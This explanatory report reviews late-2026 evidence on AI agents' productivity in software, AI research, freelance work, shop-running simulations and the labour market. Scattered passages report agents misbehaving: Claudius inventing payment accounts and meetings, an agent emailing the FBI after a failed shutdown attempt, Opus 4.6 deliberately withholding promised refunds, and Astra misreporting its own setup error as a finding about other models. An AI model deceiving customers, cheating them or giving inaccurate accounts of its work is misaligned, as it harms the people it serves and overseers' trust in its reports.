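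METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and collected more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero effect.

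METR considers even these numbers unreliable, mainly because some developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work that way, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two take 20 hours each by hand but 2 hours each with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial shows no saving.

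Other problems were less severe. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some developers away. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Several found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems right but isn't certain, because developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time, and participants in the first trial had expected savings that they didn't get.

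### Three times as fast, but how much more valuable?

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI was helping them. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

AI can make people much faster while adding much less to the value of their work, because they use it for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Imagine a researcher who spends 20 hours a week on experiments that AI can't speed up and 20 hours making charts and small tools, which AI makes five times as fast. Without AI, the same output would have taken 20 + 100 = 120 hours, so the researcher is working three times as fast. But without AI, they would have spent all 40 hours on experiments. If the charts and tools are worth as much to the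 project as 30 hours of experiments, the week has produced 50 hours' worth of value instead of 40, a gain of only 25%.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was recording a slowdown. They were mostly different people doing different work, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about the estimates.

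### More code, somewhat more software

Records of what developers produced avoid both problems, since nobody has to give up AI or estimate their own speed. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared three generations of tools using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents edit files and run commands while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take on a whole job and return a proposed change.

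The researchers determined when each developer started using a tool by combining public traces, such as the settings file that Claude Code reads when it starts, with confidential data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells its Copilot tools. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous twelve weeks and had proposed a change on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, which would hide part of its effect. They then compared each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after the start date with that developer's earlier average.

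They focused on commits. A commit is a bundle of related changes that a developer saves together with a short description. Autocomplete raised weekly commits by about 40%, adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The gain shrinks on the way to a finished product:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
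|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Changes proposed for review | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | — | +30% |

A release is a packaged version of a program with its own version number. Autonomous agents can't publish one themselves, so that cell is empty.

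The last column adds up effects from different people. Its autocomplete figures come from developers who adopted Copilot in 2022, and the rest from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the researchers never followed one group through all three generations. The figures are also averages of individual percentages, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. The three effects on commits add up to 90% among the most active quarter of developers (21%, 62% and 7%), compared with about 400% among the least active quarter.

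### How far to trust the GitHub figures

Developers tend to install new tools just before busy periods, so the extra work could look like an effect of the tool. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to two products without AI. They found no lasting effect from a paid GitHub subscription, but studied only about 1,200 subscribers. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting 23% rise. Docker may make developers more productive, but if it caused none of that rise, subtracting the same bias would shrink autocomplete's 36% to 13%, while the 109% for interactive agents would still be large.

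Two other results support a real effect. Earlier field experiments, which Demirer and Musolff also worked on, found that autocomplete raised output by about 26%, close to the new estimate. And among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A busy period would not explain why the rise coincided with the release. The timing also suggests that the gains grew more because the models improved than because users became more skilled.

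Outsiders can't check the Microsoft data, but the results don't favor Microsoft's own interactive agent, which raised commits by 43%, compared with 199% for Claude Code. The two tools may attract different kinds of programmer, so these figures don't rank them fairly. The researchers also used internal data to check what they miss when they look only at public projects. Their public traces identified 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, but captured 73% of those people's agent work.

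The releases figure is less solid than the commits figure. The researchers could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, and most hadn't. That left only 2,800 of some 17,000 Claude Code adopters. Releases rose by 29% for that group, but hardly rose for adopters of Codex or of Microsoft's interactive agent. The number of releases also doesn't show how much is in each one. If a developer releases as often as before but adds four features each time instead of two, their output has doubled but the count is the same.

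GitHub doesn't record working hours either, so some of the extra commits may come from people who enjoy programming with an agent and spend more evenings on it. That would increase total output but not output per hour, which is what METR's trials measured. This could explain part of the difference between the two results, as could the fact that METR's developers were experts working on familiar projects.

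### Do people use the extra software?

More software is reaching the public. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Android apps added to Google's store each month had been falling for years, but the decline stopped and partly reversed. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026.

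People don't use new apps more than before, though. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the total stayed flat or fell in all three stores. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

The additional apps may be poor, or more apps may be competing for the same attention, and these data can't separate the two explanations. Good apps might also need more than three months to find an audience. App stores leave out the software that companies write for their own use. A firm that writes a small program to automate its invoices benefits even though nobody downloads the program.

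### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model. At each stage of making software, people have to combine the output of the previous stage with work of their own, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what belongs together. If AI multiplies the first input by A and the human input stays the same, output is multiplied by

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

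Here θ is the weight of the AI-assisted input. With θ = 0.5, a 1% increase in either input alone raises output by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is close to 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, and extra frames alone don't make more bicycles. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

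Take two equally weighted inputs, code and review, and an elasticity of 0.25. Then ρ is −3, and tripling the amount of code gives

G = (0.5 × 3⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

or 24% more output. As the amount of code grows without limit, the first term disappears, and G approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. So a team that has tripled its code has already had nearly all the benefit it can get from writing faster, and an agent that writes a thousand times as much would add only another 2 percentage points. But if the team can also review 20% more, its total gain rises from 24% to 48%.

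The elasticity of 0.25 comes from fitting the model to the autocomplete results, the simplest case because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit gives code a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5. With these values, the model gives a 54% rise in the number of files changed for the 228% rise in lines of code, close to the measured rise of 51%. The same values put the ceiling for a single stage at 59%.

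With the same values, the model underpredicts the gains from interactive agents. Files, commits and proposed changes all increased by much more than it allows if agents only help people write code. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help with later stages, for instance by describing a change to its reviewer. If so, the bottleneck moves as agents improve, and the 30% figure for releases may not last.

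The exact value of σ deserves little weight, because the researchers fitted two numbers to five measurements and assumed that people don't shift their effort to the stage where it is most needed. If a developer saves three hours of typing and spends them on review, output would rise by more than the model predicts. Still, the model explains why a large gain in one kind of work can coexist with a small gain overall, and it implies that a firm should find out where its work is held up before it pays for faster coding.

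### Finished sooner, understood less

Studies of people using agents help explain why review is slow to speed up. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI had 20 experienced Copilot users do some tasks with Copilot and others with OpenHands, an agent none of them had used. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, the participants correctly completed 60% of their tasks with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. When they succeeded, they worked actively for 12.5 minutes with OpenHands, compared with 25.1 minutes with Copilot.

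The total time was about the same, roughly 28 minutes, because people had to wait for the agent. The saving therefore helps only if they can do other useful work while they wait. More than half (55%) disagreed that they understood the agent's output better than Copilot's. Some said the agent's changes felt hidden or hard to control, and 60% would still choose Copilot for everyday work.

A newer experiment found a large saving in total time as well. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) had 24 developers work on unfamiliar existing code. With Copilot's agent, they finished in 61.7% less time on average than with a version of Copilot that only answers questions, and they reported much less mental effort. Their code was not significantly more correct, though with so few people only a large difference would have shown up. The developers also moved from working with the tool to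 passively supervising it, which Appelt and Glauben worry will erode skills.

Demirer and colleagues also cite Suproteem Sarkar's research on agents in the coding tool Cursor, one of a group of studies reporting gains of 35–40%. Those gains are closer to the GitHub figures than to the result of METR's first trial.

Code is harder to review if it looks finished but isn't. METR (2025) had an agent attempt a small set of the tasks from its first trial, and the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the finding shows how a developer could get a working program from an agent in minutes and then spend an hour making it acceptable. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study of Cursor by He and colleagues, found that the tool sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the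 long term. More complex code takes longer to change, so measurements from the first few weeks after adoption can overstate the lasting gain.

### The researchers who build the agents

If productivity gains from agents depend on access to the best models and a lot of computing power, they should be largest at AI companies. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. It looked at how fast the company's models were improving on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

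Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

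The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that argument hard to defend.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI alone would then have brought progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

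Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, which it said was to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that even people who had seen the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way. The public wording can matter too. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

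### From faster progress to faster people

A company whose models improve twice as fast needs researchers who are sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much more:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to do so about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
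2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally and that σ is 1, so the researchers' contribution has to grow by the square of that number, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the pace, the speedup might now have to be around tenfold.

This is close to the roughly twelvefold figure that Anthropic's staff informally report. However, step 2 depends heavily on how well researchers' work can replace experiments. With the same equal weights but an elasticity of 0.25, as in the example of code and review, no amount of extra work could raise the output of new methods by more than 26%. AI research need not have the same elasticity as releasing software. But if its elasticity is anywhere near that low, either AI must also be helping researchers get more out of each experiment,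 for instance by choosing better ones, or something other than AI must explain more of the acceleration.

The agreement with staff reports isn't strong confirmation either, because such reports have been far off. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in April. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this meant Anthropic would value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, even in meetings and when thinking. It considered this very unlikely. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic gave little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because the survey was small and badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

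Records of code have a different weakness, since more code may not mean that more gets done. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, but others at METR disagree. Kwa assumes that the code is no wordier than before and that each line is worth as much. The GitHub data give a reason to doubt that, since lines of code grew more than any other measure and releases grew least.

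METR's assessment avoids these problems by measuring results, so it is the best evidence that AI can speed up a whole organisation and not just help its staff write faster. It applies mainly to improving models on well-specified tasks, where researchers can tell quickly whether a change worked. Most businesses get slower and less certain feedback.

### Who gains in late 2026?

People working on code they don't know gain the most. Both small experiments with agents used tasks of this kind, and in the Carnegie Mellon study, 70% of participants strongly agreed that the agent let them do work they couldn't have done with Copilot. The gains are smallest for experts working on projects they know well, who took longer with the tools of early 2025 than without them, and probably somewhat less time with those of late 2025. Agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could then, so these experts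 are probably saving more time today, but neither METR trial shows how much.

It is less clear whether beginners or experienced programmers benefit more. In the GitHub data, the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. But *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science* of 160,097 developers, found that the benefits went to senior ones. Both findings may be true, because some of the least active developers may be senior engineers who rarely publish code. The *Science* study also found an average rise in output of only 3.6%, but it covers AI-written code in general, and the average presumably includes many people who hardly used AI. The figure therefore reflects how widely the tools had spread more than how much an agent helps a regular user.

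The evidence supports the claim that programmers who use agents regularly finish tens of percent more software, perhaps more with the newest models, but it doesn't support the threefold gain that many of them feel. Staff at the leading AI companies may well be gaining much more. These studies offer almost no guidance about people who don't write code, such as accountants or lawyers. Their work often has no equivalent of automatic tests, so they would have to do more of the checking themselves, which is the part of the work that agents have sped up least.

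## Can agents do whole paid jobs, and do employers gain from them?

In the most realistic public test, the best agent completed about one in six freelance projects to a professional standard in July 2026, up from one in forty in October 2025. Most firms now use AI, but few can show a return in their accounts. AI's effect on total employment is still hard to detect.

### Real projects from real freelancers

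Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Remote Labor Index* mostly from jobs that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 people on Upwork, a website where firms hire freelancers, and bought samples of past work for an average of $41 each. Every sample includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the finished product. They collected 550 projects and kept 240. Half of those took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, to fit a voice recording that the client supplies.

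They left out jobs that involve physical work, results that take months to appear, or talking to the client, a difficulty that every freelancer faces. They also left out work that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as the programming behind a website, which includes some of what agents do best.

People did all the grading. Three evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decided. To pass, the agent's work had to satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's and be acceptable to a reasonable client. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

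The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but this is little evidence that the grading was reliable. Almost every project failed, and two graders who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. The standard is stricter than the market's in one way, since a client might accept slightly worse work for a tenth of the price. A second freelancer wouldn't always match the first one's work, so a fair human score would be below 100%.

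When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The *RLI* sorts the failures into overlapping groups. About 46% were of poor quality, some of them "child-like", and 36% were incomplete, such as videos that stopped early. 18% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed between views. The few successes were mostly sound editing, logos and other images, written reports and data retrieval.

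The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Because there are only 240 projects, the top score has a margin of error of about five points. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, which presumably do better.

Better models account for only part of this rise, because the testers also improved the set-up. Each agent's spending limit per project rose from $30 at launch to $50 in July, or $150 for Fable 5. In July, the agents had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed each product as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The testers added this step because agents tended to overrate their own work.

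Longer projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, which fits programming but not this mixture of work. Current agents can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A 27-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore little help in predicting what agents could do for a design studio.

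### What a one-in-six success rate is worth

Mazeika and colleagues also estimate how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if each goes to the cheapest worker who can do it. For a failed project, they use the freelancer's price and ignore what the agent spent on the attempt. Suppose a client has ten projects at $600 each, and an agent that costs $50 per attempt completes one of them. By their measure, the client saves $550 out of $6,000, or 9%. In practice the client pays for ten attempts and nine freelancers:

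10 × 50 + 9 × 600 = $5,900

This saves only $100, and if checking each attempt costs more than $10, the client loses money.

The same reasoning sets a limit for Fable 5. The average project in the test costs $633, so if the agent succeeds on projects of average value, an attempt is worth

0.158 × 633 ≈ $100

including the cost of checking it. At the median price of $200, an attempt is worth only $32. A client who knows which projects suit the agent can do much better, as in the earlier break-even calculation, and a firm that needs fifty logos has little reason to care that the agent can't transcribe music.

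Checking takes effort because the product may look better than it is. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client would have to open the model in the right software to notice this.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI graders have trouble with this too. It built an automated judge and adjusted it until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. For newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times the human figures. It still ranked the models correctly, so it could track progress, but a firm that relied on it would have accepted a lot of bad work.

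### Why other tests give much higher scores

OpenAI's test gives far more favourable results. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Other experts compared the models' work with the professionals' without knowing which was which. When the test launched, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work rated as good as the professional's or better in just under half of the comparisons.

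GDPval differs from the Remote Labor Index mainly in the kind of work it tests. Its tasks are self-contained pieces of a job, such as producing a document or a spreadsheet, and the model receives the material it needs. Mazeika and colleagues argue that success on such tasks suggests AI can help people in many professions, but doesn't show whether it can finish a whole project.

Scores on GDPval's 220 published tasks have since risen to 86%, according to Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks to AI developers. On Mercor's extended version, the best score is 65.3%, from Fable 5, which has the lowest score of the five listed models on the published tasks (78.6%). Developers may have tuned the other models to the published tasks, or Mercor's tasks may require different skills. Mercor has a commercial interest in the first explanation because it sells new tasks, but a drop of more than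 20 points for most of the models is a good reason to treat the 86% with caution.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* grants that GDPval's creators took great care to make the tasks realistic, but criticises the whole approach, comparing the search for such benchmarks to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Epoch's alternative is to give agents its own staff's work. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 of these tasks, from designing graphics to planning experiments. Each model had a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

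In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Yet they failed every task, meaning that a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to copy, but its chart was too cluttered to read easily. The models did better at coding and data analysis.

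A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models didn't meet the standard either. However, Epoch removes tasks from the test once agents can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that work. The average score could therefore stay at 65% for years while agents took over more of Epoch's work.

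Results on other tests differ just as widely. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best agent scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose eleven fields, including chip design and trading, in which they expect the best models to earn the most. The top model scored 12%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they argue against choosing occupations by their share of the economy, as tests like GDPval do, because many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of the best models.

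| Test | What the agent has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Match a professional on a whole freelance project | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval, published tasks | Produce one piece of office work | 86.0% |
| GDPval, Mercor's extended set | Produce one piece of office work, on different tasks | 65.3% |
| APEX-Agents | Complete multi-hour tasks in finance, law and consulting | 75.5% |
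| Epoch's own work | Meet an employer's criteria, with partial credit | 65% (October 2026) |
| GDPx | Complete difficult tasks in eleven high-value fields | 12% (early November 2026) |

Partial credit explains some of this spread. If a job has ten independent requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, it scores 90% on a checklist but meets all ten only 35% of the time. An employer who has to find and fix the remaining faults may save time, but can't yet leave the job to the agent.

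### Agents that ran a shop

Running a business takes thousands of small decisions whose effects build up, and single projects don't test this. In early 2025 the company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but every model had some runs that collapsed.

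In one of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived. When that failed, it decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow. The daily fee continued, and the agent emailed the FBI to report it as a financial crime. Andon Labs found no clear link between such collapses and when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them. A better explanation may be that a history full of mistakes made further mistakes more likely, as in the experiments on compounding errors.

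Anthropic and Andon Labs then tested an agent in a real shop. In Project Vend, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, ran a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People restocked the shelves, while the agent chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over the chat program Slack. The business's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

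Many of the losses came from giving in to customers. Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It bought metal cubes after a customer asked for one as a joke, and sold them for less than they had cost. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

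It also made up facts. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. At the end of March it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and wrote that it had signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next day it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Claudius now ran on newer models and had a customer database and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as requiring Claudius to look up a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused,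 perhaps because it shared Claudius's underlying model and training to be helpful.

Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the procedures together, so their separate effects are unknown. The progress also depended on customers not trying hard to exploit the shop. When the *Wall Street Journal* installed a version in its newsroom that month, reporters used forged documents and persistent argument to get almost everything free. The agent also bought a PlayStation and a live fish, and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

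Newer models have done much better in the simulation. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned its $500 into about $8,000 in a harder version of Vending-Bench that runs for a simulated year. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Some of Opus 4.6's profit came from methods that would get a real shop into trouble, such as promising a customer a refund and deliberately not sending it. Losing track of deliveries had become a smaller problem, but agents still had difficulty holding firm with customers without cheating them, and profit doesn't show whether they did so.

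### Did 95% of corporate projects fail?

The most quoted statistic about employers comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project. News stories said that 95% of companies' AI projects had produced no return. The report drew on about 300 publicly announced projects, interviews at 52 organisations, and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences.

The figure covers AI tools that companies buy or build for a particular task. In the report, 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a trial, and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% includes organisations that never tried one. Of those that ran a trial, a quarter succeeded. More organisations, 40%, put general tools such as ChatGPT into use.

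The report also defined "success" loosely, as users or executives having noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and the researchers didn't check company accounts. People who attend AI conferences aren't a random sample of managers either. NANDA had an interest in finding that existing products failed, because it develops technology for connecting agents and the report recommends agents that remember and learn as the remedy. The data predate most of the progress in agents. The report is reasonable evidence that few firms had made specialised AI tools work by early 2025, but it doesn't establish what share of projects failed.

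### What executives report

In McKinsey's annual survey, published in November 2025, 39% of executives said AI had affected their company's operating profit, and most of these put the effect at less than 5% of profit. A year later, the outsourcing company Genpact found that 79% of the firms it surveyed were using agents and 49% of initiatives had delivered the expected value. Only 15% of firms had fully tied their AI spending to profit and loss.

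These are executives' own reports, and both publishers sell advice or services related to AI. Genpact's 49% is ten times the MIT figure, but they measure different things. An initiative can deliver its expected value if the firm expected little. And if 85% of firms haven't fully connected their spending with their accounts, most of the judgments about value are presumably estimates by people who approved the spending. Programmers' estimates of their own speed were wrong by 40 percentage points in METR's first trial, and there is no obvious reason to expect managers' estimates to be more accurate.

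Surveys that central banks help run have more careful samples. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. These answers are still opinions, but the executives weren't selected for their interest in AI and had no product to defend.

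### What payrolls show

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that chatbots were expected to affect, including software developers, accountants and customer-service staff. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, so those results did not rely on workers' opinions. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time, but the records showed no effect on pay or hours, and the data were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

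This is strong evidence about chatbots up to 2024 but almost no evidence about agents, which barely worked at the time. It also doesn't measure profits. If accountants finish their work 3% sooner, their employer gains when they use the time for more work but not when they take longer breaks, and their pay and recorded hours look the same either way.

American payroll data suggest a larger effect on young workers. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, but something other than AI could still have reduced employment among junior staff in these occupations. For example, technology firms may have hired too many of them during the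 pandemic.

Any such losses are too small or too concentrated to stop the wider labour market from growing. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026), an economist's weekly review, reports mounting evidence that the US recovery had regained momentum. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work has shifted between services, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in these findings, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork takes a share of what freelancers earn.

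Call centres are the obvious place to look for lost jobs, because much of the work is text and speech on a computer. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline, about 2% a year, followed a decade of growth. It began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, though the timing alone doesn't show that chatbots caused it.

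By contrast, the industry's association in the Philippines, one of the world's largest call-centre locations, says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in November 2026. That figure includes back-office work such as bookkeeping, and the association has an interest in showing growth. Both figures could still be right, because employers in rich countries may be cutting their own call centres and sending some of the remaining work abroad.

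Even where the work seems suitable, employers can misjudge how much of it an agent has replaced. After introducing a voice bot, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 customer-service jobs, then reversed the decision in August 2025. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the staff union said call volumes were rising and managers were answering phones.

### Why are the returns so small?

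Weak agents, unchanged ways of working and slow or noisy data could each explain the small returns, but they lead to different expectations.

If the agents aren't good enough, returns should differ by type of work and rise when better models arrive, even in firms that change nothing else. Both of these things happen. Epoch began to automate its basic charts as soon as a model could make them reliably, and developers' output on GitHub rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. For whole projects outside programming, the Remote Labor Index measures how far agents fall short, and reorganising a firm would not have fixed failures such as misshapen 3D models.

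If the problem is how firms organise work, firms with the same models should get very different results. McKinsey's 2025 survey found that the companies reporting the largest gains were nearly three times as likely as others to have fundamentally redesigned their workflows. But well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money, so this doesn't show that the redesign caused the gains. The weak-link pattern in software, where releases have grown far less than code, is better evidence. Faster reviews or fewer approvals would help even if the agents stayed the same.

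Redesign isn't always necessary, though. An earlier study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, found that a tool suggesting replies raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%. The company added the tool to the software its staff already used.

The remaining explanation is that the gains exist but don't yet show. Suppose a fifth of a firm's employees use agents and each gets 25% more done, so that the same work takes 20% less of their time. If wages are 60% of the firm's costs, the most it can save is

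0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.4% of costs

Nobody would notice a small effect in a firm whose costs vary by 5% from year to year for other reasons, which may be why so many executives report none.

That explanation works less well for large datasets, where such variation averages out. Across 6,000 firms with independent variation of 5%, the average would be accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point. The Danish study could have detected a 1% change in pay or hours and found none, so the effects of chatbots on workers in 2024 were very small, not hidden by noise. The data are too old to measure the effects of late-2026 agents. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues covered a three-year period in which useful coding agents existed only for the last part, and agents that can finish one freelance project in six arrived after it was published.

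Each explanation fits a different part of the evidence. Most whole jobs outside programming are still too hard for agents. In programming, where agents are good, review and release limit the gains. No published payroll study yet covers enough of 2026 to show whether employers who use the newest agents need fewer people or get more from the ones they have.

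## Can agents find new results and judge what is worth doing?

AI agents solved dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics in the second half of 2026. So they can find results that people had missed, at least where a proof can confirm them. There is much less evidence that they can judge which questions are worth working on.

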